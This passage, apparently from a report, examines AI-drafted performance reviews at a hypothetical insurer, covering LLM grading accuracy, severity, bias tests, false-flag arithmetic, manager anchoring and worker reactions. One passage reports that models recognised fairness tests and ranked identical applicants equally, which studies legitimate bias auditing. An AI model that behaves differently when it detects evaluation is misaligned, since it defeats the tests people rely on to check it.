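By this measure, recent models do well on written work. In *From Text to Insight* (2026), Li, Zhou and Xu compared models including GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with human raters on 744 pieces of knowledge work, using the consensus of outside experts as the benchmark. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.62 with the expert consensus, compared with 0.50 for the pooled ratings of ordinary human raters. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored how well people communicated in clinical conversations. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the human consensus, in the upper range of the individual human raters.

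This is good evidence that a model can grade a text it is given, but much weaker evidence that it can grade a person's half-year of work from whatever traces that work left. It also doesn't support the insurer's score, which relies mainly on claims closed and speed of reply.

Some comparisons are also biased in the model's favor. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model's ratings correlated at 0.72 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.16 on average. Averaging 16 people's ratings cancels out much of their individual noise, so almost any sensible rater will agree better with the average than with one colleague. A fair test would also compare each expert with the average of the others, as the clinical study did.

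A second model can't replace the human raters either. In *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, scores from three small models in the Claude 4.5, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 families correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.86, but with human ratings at only about 0.6 to 0.7. The models' scores therefore shared some patterns that the human ratings lacked.

Correlation also doesn't measure *severity*, a rater's tendency to mark everyone high or low. If a model gives every handler 20 points less than an expert would, the correlation is still 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models, including Claude versions from 4 to 4.6, graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model marked essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the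 harshest marked them 189 points below it.

Severity matters whenever there is a pass mark, such as the insurer's target of 75. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest models, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores using 100 essays that humans had already graded. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of essays now wrongly passed. About a quarter of essays still got the wrong result, even after a correction that most employers wouldn't think to make.

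When two raters sort cases into categories, such as "poor performer" or not, people often report the percentage of cases on which the raters agree. This can mislead when one category is rare. Suppose an expert panel and the insurer's score each flag 10 of 100 handlers, but only four handlers are on both lists. The two still agree on 88 handlers, because both flagged four and neither flagged 84. If each had picked 10 handlers at random, they would have agreed on about 82.

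Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise 88% agreement for this score. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found a similar gap with models from the time of Claude 2.1. The models agreed with human raters up to 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44.

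### Scoring the same work again

The easiest test is to submit the same work several times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) did this with several models on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Newer models still give the same work different scores from run to run, some much more than others. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten research papers ten times each, scoring them from 1 to 10. The scores for a single paper had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.5 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With that much spread, two runs on the same paper will commonly differ by a point or more. A difference of that size on the insurer's five-grade scale could determine an employee's bonus.

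Averaging several runs makes a score steadier, but it can't remove a consistent error. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough for good consistency, but the models still scored too harshly.

Scores can also change when the vendor updates the model. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. A drop of that size would take one of the insurer's handlers from 80 to about 67, below the target, even if the handler's work hadn't changed. The insurer could check for such shifts fairly easily by keeping a fixed set of old claims and rescoring them before and after each update. Sunkavalli calculates that doing this with 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study, and that about 100 essays would have revealed the smallest.

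### Changing only the length, style or name

To test for bias, a tester copies a piece of work, changes one thing that shouldn't matter, and has the model score both versions. The model first has to score the same version more than once, because a difference between the two versions means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs on the same one.

*Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) reports a small test in which adding a sentence with no useful content to pieces of coaching feedback barely raised GPT-4o's average score for specificity, from 2.95 to 3.00. Almog and colleagues found a larger association between caption length and score. An extra 100 characters went with about half a point more out of 9 from GPT-4o and a full point more from human graders. The longer captions may really have been better, though, since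 nobody had padded them on purpose.

Confident wording had a much larger effect. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in both a confident and a cautious style while keeping the content the same. All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most affected. It would have accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and done the opposite for 2.8%.

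The cautious copies had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so differences between real colleagues should have a smaller effect. The result is still worrying for an insurer, because caution is part of what it pays underwriters for. An underwriter who writes that a roof "may not survive another winter" could score lower than a colleague who is sure about everything.

In the same experiment, none of the six models showed a statistically significant preference between papers rewritten to resemble native English and papers rewritten to resemble non-native English. To check that their test could detect a bias, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style, and strong preferences for native-like English then appeared. But the non-native versions were grammatical, publishable English, so the result is less reassuring for a handler who makes mistakes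 in her second language.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models ranking four candidates favoured whoever was listed first, by about a tenth of a place. Employers that use a model to compare people should repeat the comparison with the order shuffled.

Most of the evidence on how names affect models' judgments comes from hiring, so it bears only indirectly on staff reviews. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about job applicants, borrowers and patients whose files differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and gender showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

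Other recent tests have found differences, but their direction varies. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found four significant results out of 34, and names typical of white men scored lowest in all four. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found 29 significant differences between groups of names in one model, Nemotron, and none in the other three models it tested. An employer therefore can't rely on a test that found no differences in a different model from its own.

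Changing only the name can also miss the way gender usually enters a review. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions had the same work history but differed in name, title, pronouns and adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models suggested salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives explained the rest. If colleagues at the insurer describe women as supportive and men as decisive, a model that reads their comments may grade men and women differently.

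The bias may also appear in written text rather than in a score. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined model-written summaries of people's life stories, which emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women. Larger models were not necessarily better. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their written feedback on essays changed more in response to indirect clues to the writer's gender than to an explicit statement of it in the prompt.

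One reason may be that models recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal, and in 89% of cases correctly described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore mixed the applications they were comparing with others of different quality. They also planted differences of known size to check their method, which reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. An employer that reports "no bias found" should say how large a bias its test could have missed.

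### How many flags are wrong

Even a score that passes most of these tests can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 400 staff are poor performers, and the score flags 70% of them and 10% of the other 380. It then flags 14 poor performers and 38 people whose work is acceptable, so 73% of the 52 flags are wrong.

This happens because there are 19 times as many acceptable performers as poor ones, so a small error rate among them produces a lot of people. If *p* is the share of poor performers, *c* the share of them that the score catches and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags,

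share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

The table changes one rate at a time.

| Change | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 38 | 73% |
| Score catches 50% of poor performers | 10 | 38 | 79% |
| Score catches 90% of poor performers | 18 | 38 | 68% |
| Score wrongly flags 20% of the rest | 14 | 76 | 84% |
| Score wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 14 | 19 | 58% |
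| Score wrongly flags 2% of the rest | 14 | about 8 | 35% |
| 10 of the 400 are poor performers | 7 | 39 | 85% |
| 80 of the 400 are poor performers | 56 | 32 | 36% |

Catching more of the poor performers barely makes the flags more accurate. Even if the score caught all 20, 66% of the flags would be wrong. The share of other workers wrongly flagged matters far more, and it has to fall below 3.7% before most flags are correct. A vendor that advertises only how many poor performers its product finds leaves out that rate.

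The insurer starts a dismissal procedure only after two grades of 1 in a row. If each flag led to a grade of 1 and the errors were random, only about four of the 38 wrongly flagged people would be flagged again, along with about ten of the truly poor performers. But the errors probably aren't random, so the rule probably protects people less than this. A handler whose score is low because she trains colleagues will have a low score again in December if she is still training them. In the worst case, all 38 people are wrongly flagged again, and the second grade seems to confirm the first.

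An employer also has to estimate these rates from its blind ratings, and a firm of 400 can't estimate them precisely. With only 20 poor performers, a measured catch rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. The rate of wrongful flags is easier to measure because there are more acceptable performers to check. Ten wrong flags among 100 of them would put the true rate between roughly 5% and 18%.

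### Managers' ratings under the same tests

None of this means that managers do better, and the fair comparison is with the managers who would otherwise do the rating.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compared performance ratings by people and by a language model. Online workers had typed out ten pages of text from hard-to-read images. Other participants, acting as supervisors, saw the result of one randomly chosen page and estimated each worker's overall performance from 0 to 100. The researchers later gave GPT-5 mini the same information.

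The page result and whether a bonus depended on the rating together explained 99% of the variation in the model's ratings but only 27% in the supervisors' ratings. The supervisors knew nothing else about the individual workers, so most of the remaining 73% must have come from the supervisors themselves. Two supervisors who saw the same result often gave very different ratings. Unlike the model, supervisors also added almost 10 points when a worker's bonus depended on the rating. The model's estimates were closer to the truth than the supervisors' by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

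That task had right answers. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5 mini one without an objective standard, which was to sort the heads of the 500 largest US listed companies into five equal groups by performance. It put 0.2% of them in the bottom group. Managers, too, are usually reluctant to give low marks.

People have biases too. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not find a bias against non-native-like English in the models, but they cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same research lower when it is written that way.

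Training helps human raters a great deal. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, pairs of trained human raters differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. Few managers get similar training before they grade their staff.

The same arithmetic applies to managers' flags. Suppose the insurer's managers, who dislike giving low grades, flag 30% of the poor performers and 2% of everyone else. They correctly flag 6 of the 20 poor performers and wrongly flag about 8 other people, so 56% of their flags are wrong. The score correctly flags 14 but wrongly flags 38. If a flag only leads to an offer of help, the firm may well prefer the score. If it leads towards dismissal, wrongly flagging 30 more people is a serious harm to weigh against finding eight more poor performers.

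Rilke and Sliwka's experiment also removed a manager's main advantage, which is knowing things that aren't in the record. The claims handler's manager, for example, may have asked her to train the two newcomers. A fair trial at the insurer would let managers use everything they know to rate their staff before seeing the scores, and then compare the managers' ratings and the scores with the confidential panel's ratings.

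## Checking whether managers really judge the reviews a model drafts

The claims handler's manager asked her to train the two newcomers, so the manager knows why she closed fewer claims. This knowledge helps her only if the manager uses it before signing a draft that proposes a rating of 2. The insurer formally allows managers to change anything in a draft. An assessor needs to find out how often they make changes that matter, and whether they can do so in practice.

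### How many managers use drafts

JPMorgan Chase lets managers use AI to help write performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025). The business magazine Raconteur reports that the bank leaves pay and bonus decisions to managers, and that Citi and IBM also have in-house tools for writing year-end appraisals. Reworked, a trade publication, describes a company where AI scores how staff handled each customer-support ticket and gives managers a summary to base the review on.

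Data on how many managers in general use AI for reviews is poor. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by the company Headway in 2026 had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. The article compares this with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. But the older figure appears to come from a different company, ZeroBounce, which surveyed 1,000 US professionals, according to TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI*. The two figures therefore don't show that use has fallen.

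Reworked also cites a 2025 Resume Builder survey of more than 1,300 managers, in which 91% used AI to assess performance. That survey probably counts only managers who already use AI to manage people, since its figure is so far above Headway's 33%. In figures from the software company HubSpot, 35% of respondents, including both staff and managers, had used AI somewhere in their review process. All of these surveys come from companies with something to sell. An employer that hasn't surveyed its own managers can reasonably guess that a third of them use AI for reviews.

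Banning the practice may only hide it. Bloomberg Law notes that many managers use chatbots for reviews whether or not their employer approves, and a draft written on a private account leaves no record in the firm's audit log. Only a third of managers who use AI for decisions such as raises and promotions have had formal training in it, according to Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), which also draws on Resume Builder. Axios adds that the survey doesn't show whether these managers use AI to organise their notes or to make the decision.

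### From the prompt to the bonus

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to redraft the handler's review and mentions that the handler has had a slow six months. The manager has then given the assistant a judgment of the handler's work before it starts the redraft. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim made beforehand can change an AI judge's verdict even when the model can inspect the evidence.

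The assistant then retrieves her records, which may include her last grade. A model that sees earlier scores judges less independently, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026). At the insurer, two grades of 1 in a row start a dismissal procedure, so the second should be a fresh judgement. But the model may have read the first before proposing it. The firm could keep old grades out of the search. Telling the model to ignore all earlier information is riskier, because *Grounded but Not Immune* found that suppressing its influence can also remove helpful corrections.

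Next comes the draft. Consider two ways of describing the handler's half-year:

- "Her closed claims fell from 100 a month to 70, although she also helped to train two colleagues."
- "She trained two colleagues, who now close 20 more claims a month between them, while carrying a reduced caseload of her own."

Two drafts of the same review can both be accurate, yet one can read like a 2 and the other like a 4. A manager who sees only one of them may not notice that its wording has influenced the rating. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gives examples from hiring, where models summarised résumés under different names. In one pair, GPT-4o mini's summary under one name mentioned project management and a fit for an "innovative" workplace, while its summary under another name mentioned user consultation and "communicative" work. The researchers chose these pairs because the differences were large, so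 the examples don't show how common the problem is.

After the manager edits the draft, many firms hold a *calibration* meeting, where managers compare and adjust their ratings. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal describe the process at a global financial firm in *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?* Employees rate themselves by the end of October, managers rate them by the end of November, and most employees hear the calibrated result in December. The firm encourages managers to give about 5% of staff the top grade, 25% the next, 45% the middle one, 20% the one below and 5% the lowest.

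Bohnet and colleagues had no data on what happens in the meetings, but a draft could easily influence them. Most of the managers at a meeting have never worked with the handler and know her only from the text. If the firm has targets for each grade, raising her grade to a 3 may also mean lowering somebody else's. Her manager has a much better chance of correcting the grade before the meeting than during it.

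At the insurer, the grade sets the bonus, so nobody decides it separately. JPMorgan's rule keeps a human decision at this stage, but it protects staff only if the manager relies on something besides the draft.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, even if it is uninformative. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues tested it on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, repeating an Italian experiment on anchoring to last year's ratings. Participants rated a fictional employee from 0 to 100, giving an average of 69.7 after a low anchor and 88.2 after a high one. The gap is 1.96 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

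But the participants had little other information, and managers who know their staff are probably harder to sway. Bohnet and colleagues found a much smaller effect in real reviews. Managers at the financial firm normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own, but in 2016 the firm ran short of time and didn't pass them on. Managers' ratings fell by only about 0.03 on the five-point scale, equivalent to three in every 100 people dropping one grade. The correlation between self-ratings and managers' ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

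This wasn't a randomised experiment, and managers may have anchored on the previous year's ratings instead, since the correlation between those and their new ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.43. Managers also have reason to discount self-ratings, because employees tend to rate themselves generously. That reason doesn't apply to a model's draft, which is also written in the manager's voice. A drafted grade therefore probably has more influence than a self-rating and less than the anchor in the survey experiment.

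Nagtegaal and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They asked people to write down two reasons why the anchor was wrong. The average fell from 88.2 to 81.6 after the high anchor and rose from 69.7 to 71.7 after the low one, so the gap between the groups shrank by almost half. They asked for only two reasons because people who struggle to think of a tenth may decide that the anchor was right.

The insurer could build this into its review form, but people in the experiment were told whether the anchor was too high or too low, and a manager reading a draft doesn't know that. The form could ask managers for one reason the grade might be too high and one reason it might be too low, which seems sensible but needs testing.

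### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied it with 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's advice so they could control its bias.

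For high-status jobs, people chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time when they had no advice. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias and favoured white candidates 74% of the time, people favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor followed it to some extent, and were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

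But the four candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't lead to a worse choice, and nothing in the résumés contradicted it. The handler's manager, by contrast, has a specific reason to disagree with the draft, so the experiment is a closer match for a manager who barely knows an employee and has four minutes for the review.

Professionals seem less likely to follow an AI's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of those choices performed. Even when the AI rated one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the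 time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

The advice still changed their decisions. One version of the AI used gender and nationality, and it shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants followed this version as often as the one that did not use those details, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

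An assessor therefore shouldn't treat frequent disagreement with the model as proof of good judgement. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and in Bohnet and colleagues' data the managers themselves introduced most of the race gap in ratings. A firm should check changed grades for bias as well as unchanged ones. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A useful rule at the insurer would require managers to reconsider the grade whenever they know of substantial work that the draft leaves out.

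### The case for drafting

Raconteur cites a Deloitte survey in which 61% of managers and 72% of workers could not confidently say they trusted their organisation's performance management. Supporters of using language models to draft reviews argue that it saves time, draws on more evidence than a manager can remember and gives less weight to recent events.

The best evidence on whether drafts save time comes from medicine, where clinicians edit model-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of this practice. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. An employer should therefore time its managers as well as ask them whether the tool helps.

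The argument about evidence is stronger. In HubSpot's figures, 40% of respondents found specific, observable feedback the hardest to write, and an assistant can find dates and examples that a manager has forgotten. It can also miss or invent things, so the benefit depends on how well the manager checks the draft. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though omissions were harder to catch. Clinicians check notes on appointments they attended, whereas managers were not present for most of what an employee did in six months.

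A model can search records from January as easily as those from June, but only if they still exist. If the insurer deletes chats after 90 days, a review drafted at the end of June can't draw on any chat from before April. Models can also neglect parts of a long record, as Cunningham and colleagues found with speakers in the middle of parliamentary debates. The insurer can test for this by dating the evidence in each draft. If work was spread evenly over the half-year, about half of the examples should come from the first three months.

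Managers can get some of these benefits without letting the model write the first draft. In HubSpot's figures, 35% paste in their own draft and ask the AI to make it stronger. Dellarocas (2026) notes in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews* that many managers use AI to polish their text, and argues that it would be more valuable for highlighting what makes an employee exceptional. A manager who has already written down a grade and the reasons for it has a judgement to compare with the model's.

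### Signs that a signature means little

Whatever test of human review a statute sets, an assessor can learn a good deal from the firm's own records.

The quickest check is to see whether managers can open the sources a draft review relies on. If a sentence in a model's draft review of an employee relies on an email the manager can't open, the manager can only trust the sentence or delete it. The firm could solve this by limiting drafts to records that both the manager and the employee can open. Giving managers access to everyone's email would be a bad solution.

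Edits are also informative if the assessor separates changes of substance from changes of style. A common measure, *edit distance*, counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another, so a manager who replaces "good" with "strong" throughout can score higher than one who changes a grade from 2 to 3. Assessors also can't reliably tell from the finished review whether a person wrote it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a small study of replies to patients in which participants correctly identified 73% of the messages written by GPT-3.5, but only half of those written by doctors.

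Unchanged grades are much stronger evidence of careless checking when they occur across a whole firm than when they come from one manager. Suppose careful checking would change one proposed grade in ten. A careful manager with 12 reviews would leave every grade unchanged 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If all the insurer's managers checked carefully, the chance of no changes across its 360 reviews would be practically zero.

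The time a manager spends on a drafted review is useful evidence mainly when it is short. Nobody can check six months of work in two minutes, but a log showing 40 minutes may only mean that the manager left the review open while doing something else. Managers will also learn to produce whatever pattern the firm rewards, so it is safer to use these figures to audit the process than to set managers a quota of edits.

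Two experiments would give firmer evidence. In one, the insurer hides the draft for a random half of each manager's staff until the manager has entered a grade. If managers match the model's grade 60% of the time without seeing it and 95% of the time after seeing it, seeing the draft changes roughly a third of the grades. In the other, HR adds a false but harmless statement to one draft per manager, such as a project the employee never worked on, and counts how many of the 40 managers remove it. HR should warn managers about this beforehand and must remove any false statements they leave in before employees see their reviews.

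### The hours needed for 12 reviews

Suppose one of the insurer's managers goes on leave and three colleagues each take over three of her nine people. Each colleague now has 12 reviews to sign. The times below are assumptions, which the firm should replace with its own measurements.

| Task | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| Write down a grade and the main reasons before opening the draft | 20 |
| Open the sources for ten statements, at three minutes each | 30 |
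| Ask the employee and one colleague what is missing | 30 |
| Correct the text and settle the grade | 20 |
| Total | 100 |

Twelve reviews take 20 hours at this rate. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, a manager would finish all 12 reviews in 54 minutes, but a clinical note typically covers one appointment, while each review covers half a year.

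If writing a review without AI takes two hours, a batch of 12 takes 24. A manager who has the model draft the reviews and checks them properly saves four hours, while one who signs each draft after five minutes saves 23. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from skipping the checks, so an employer that bought the tool to save 23 hours per manager has in effect planned for managers to skip them.

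The insurer could reduce the work by having the model cite fewer statements, each with a link to its source. It could also reserve the fullest checks for proposed grades of 1 and 2, but a draft that gave an excellent underwriter a 3 would get less attention, and she would lose part of her bonus without anyone noticing. Checking all 360 reviews in full takes 600 hours twice a year. If the firm instead gives a manager with 12 reviews one four-hour afternoon, each employee gets 20 minutes, which is enough time to write down an independent grade but not to open any sources.

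## Measuring how people work when a model evaluates them

A score can be accurate on old files and still do harm, because people change how they work once they know who or what is judging them. The claims handler, who now has a score of 61 and a target of 75, might write longer letters, take less care over each one, or stop training colleagues because that doesn't count toward her score. Four recent experiments tested how people respond when a model evaluates them, and an older, much larger literature covers electronic monitoring in general.

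### Longer text in less time

In November 2024, Almog and colleagues had 208 online workers in the United States write captions for 20 photographs each, showing scenes such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and the workers knew that the evaluator would look for interest, effort and accuracy. A caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned $1. A random half of the workers learned that ChatGPT would evaluate the captions, and the other half learned that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other.

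The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds in the other group. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests they had more outside help, some of it from chatbots. Pasting explains the time saving but not the extra length, since the time gap disappears when the groups are compared separately on typed and pasted captions.

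The results on quality are less clear. GPT-4o and three students graded every caption. GPT-4o graded the captions written for a person higher, at 6.32 out of 9, compared with 6.05 for those written for ChatGPT. The students graded the ones written for ChatGPT slightly higher, at 5.07 compared with 4.97. Among captions of the same length, both graded those written for a person higher, by 12% to 20% of a standard deviation.

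Almog and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation lowers the quality of captions of a given length. However, the evaluator also changed caption length, which weakens this comparison. A 250-character caption was average in the ChatGPT group but longer than average in the other group, where its writer may have been more motivated. The finding is plausible but less well supported than the findings on length and time.

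Employers will be tempted to use model grading anyway because it is much cheaper. Grading a caption once cost about 0.3 cents with GPT-4o and 52 cents with a student grader.

### Less effort from people who care less

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied people with a reason to work other than money. They asked 2,280 online participants to help with a good cause, and 1,491 agreed to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. The researchers randomly varied whether people or an AI would evaluate the message, and whether a good evaluation earned money. Paid writers got one cent per point, up to $1, and $10 if their message was among the best 20. The researchers also secretly timed the writing.

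Volunteers who worked for a human evaluator without performance pay spent 294 seconds on average. Performance pay added about 42 seconds. Among writers who received it, those with an AI evaluator spent 23 seconds less than those with a human one, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among writers without performance pay, the gap was only seven seconds, which could easily be chance.

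These averages combine two groups that the researchers had planned to compare. Before the task, participants had said how high a priority the government should give food shortages. Among the half who gave them a lower priority, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with pay, or 12% to 14%. It had no detectable effect among the half who gave them a higher priority.

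A separate group of 1,000 people rated the messages from 0 to 100. Among the less committed unpaid writers, AI evaluation lowered the ratings by about 3.5 points. The reduced writing time probably doesn't fully explain this, since an extra 36 seconds of writing was associated with a rating only about half a point higher. The writers may also have concentrated less, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be close to zero.

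One possible remedy is to make the AI evaluate work more like a person would. Abel and colleagues truthfully told some unpaid writers that the AI would look for messages that were sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable. These writers expected emotional language to count for more, but they did not rate the AI as fairer or better at spotting good messages, and they worked no harder.

Doubt about the AI's ability was the main reason the researchers could measure. On a scale from 0 to 10, unpaid writers rated the AI about a point lower than human evaluators at identifying effective messages. Among less committed writers, accounting for this doubt reduced the loss of writing time from 41 to 31 seconds, leaving three quarters of the loss unexplained. Some people may find writing for a machine less rewarding. In the caption experiment, too, workers said they would be happier about a high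 score from a person (4.41 out of 5) than from ChatGPT (4.09).

The insurer's committed staff may therefore work much as before, while those who already care little about the job may do less. A firm-wide average could hide this difference.

### Presenting oneself as analytical

People also change which of their qualities they show. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly set in job or college applications. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

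In one study, participants rated their own analytical thinking on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. The increase was more than twice as large for the AI as for the human. If an employer had required a score of 6, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment.

The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes to win a place in a research pool, and those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked their analytical attributes higher. Freelancers applying for a real event-planning job showed a similar shift, though the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement. The differences were usually small to moderate.

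Participants behaved this way because they believed that AI values analysis over intuition. When the researchers asked people to write down why that belief might be wrong, the effect disappeared. Telling applicants that an AI would make the first assessment and a person the final decision reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The insurer's process is fairly similar, with a model drafting the review and a manager signing it.

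Most of this evidence concerns what applicants say about themselves. Existing staff have less room to describe themselves differently to a manager who knows them, but they do choose what to write down. An underwriter who visits a bakery and feels the owner is hiding something might once have noted that in the file. If she expects a model to grade the file, she may include only the sprinkler certificate and the loss history. In one of the studies, people facing evaluation by an AI also described themselves as less creative and less attentive to ethical and social considerations, although the researchers treated these results as exploratory.

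The insurer could tell its underwriters that the model gives credit for hunches and caution, but only if its own tests show that it does. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that several current models prefer confident wording, so underwriters who leave out their doubts may be correctly guessing how the model will evaluate them.

### Lower pay without protest

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 workers already played the game, and before starting they rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. In three ten-minute rounds they tried to make an iron pickaxe. After each round a manager rated them on the same scale, and the rating set their pay at 0, 20 or 50 cents.

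Some workers had a human manager, another player who had done very well in training. Others had an AI that followed rules based on how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The human managers paid 29 cents a round on average and the AI paid 18, about 40% less. Nearly all of the gap came from the top grade, which human managers gave 46% of the time and the AI gave 1%.

The AI assigned this lower pay without the workers' agreement, and they kept working. On average, they rated their treatment just as fair as the other group rated theirs, and they showed no detectable loss of motivation. People felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves, but the AI's rating had much less effect on how fair they thought their treatment was. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from software less personally because they see no disrespect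 in it.

This result may be worse for workers than a collapse in effort. An employer that underpays people usually gets some warning, such as complaints, slower work or resignations, and the cost of these gives it a reason to stop. Here the employer would have seen the same motivation while paying 40% less, a danger Dong and colleagues call "silent exploitation".

Suppose the insurer's managers would have given 90 of the 360 staff a grade of 4, worth €1,000 more than a 3, but the model's drafts propose a 4 for only ten of those 90. If the managers sign the drafts unchanged, the firm saves €80,000 in that round of reviews. Each of the other 80 people sees only an ordinary 3 with a reasonable explanation.

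If pay had followed the workers' own ratings, it would have averaged about 28 cents, close to what the human managers paid. This weakens one defense of the AI, that the human managers were too generous, although no objective standard existed for an "advanced" player.

However, a second AI, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid workers 60% less than the human managers did, and workers' motivation and sense of fairness fell. When human managers gave the ratings after seeing the first AI's recommendation, workers reacted to low ratings much as they did to those from a human alone. So a review that comes from a manager may still provoke objections, which is an argument for having managers deliver and defend the grade themselves. But workers in the experiment could not talk to each other, while the 80 disappointed people at the insurer would discuss their reviews.

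### Monitoring, performance and stress

These experiments mostly compare an AI evaluator with a human one. The insurer's staff previously had no weekly summary and now have one, so studies that compare monitored with unmonitored workers are also relevant. *Meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies, give the best overview.

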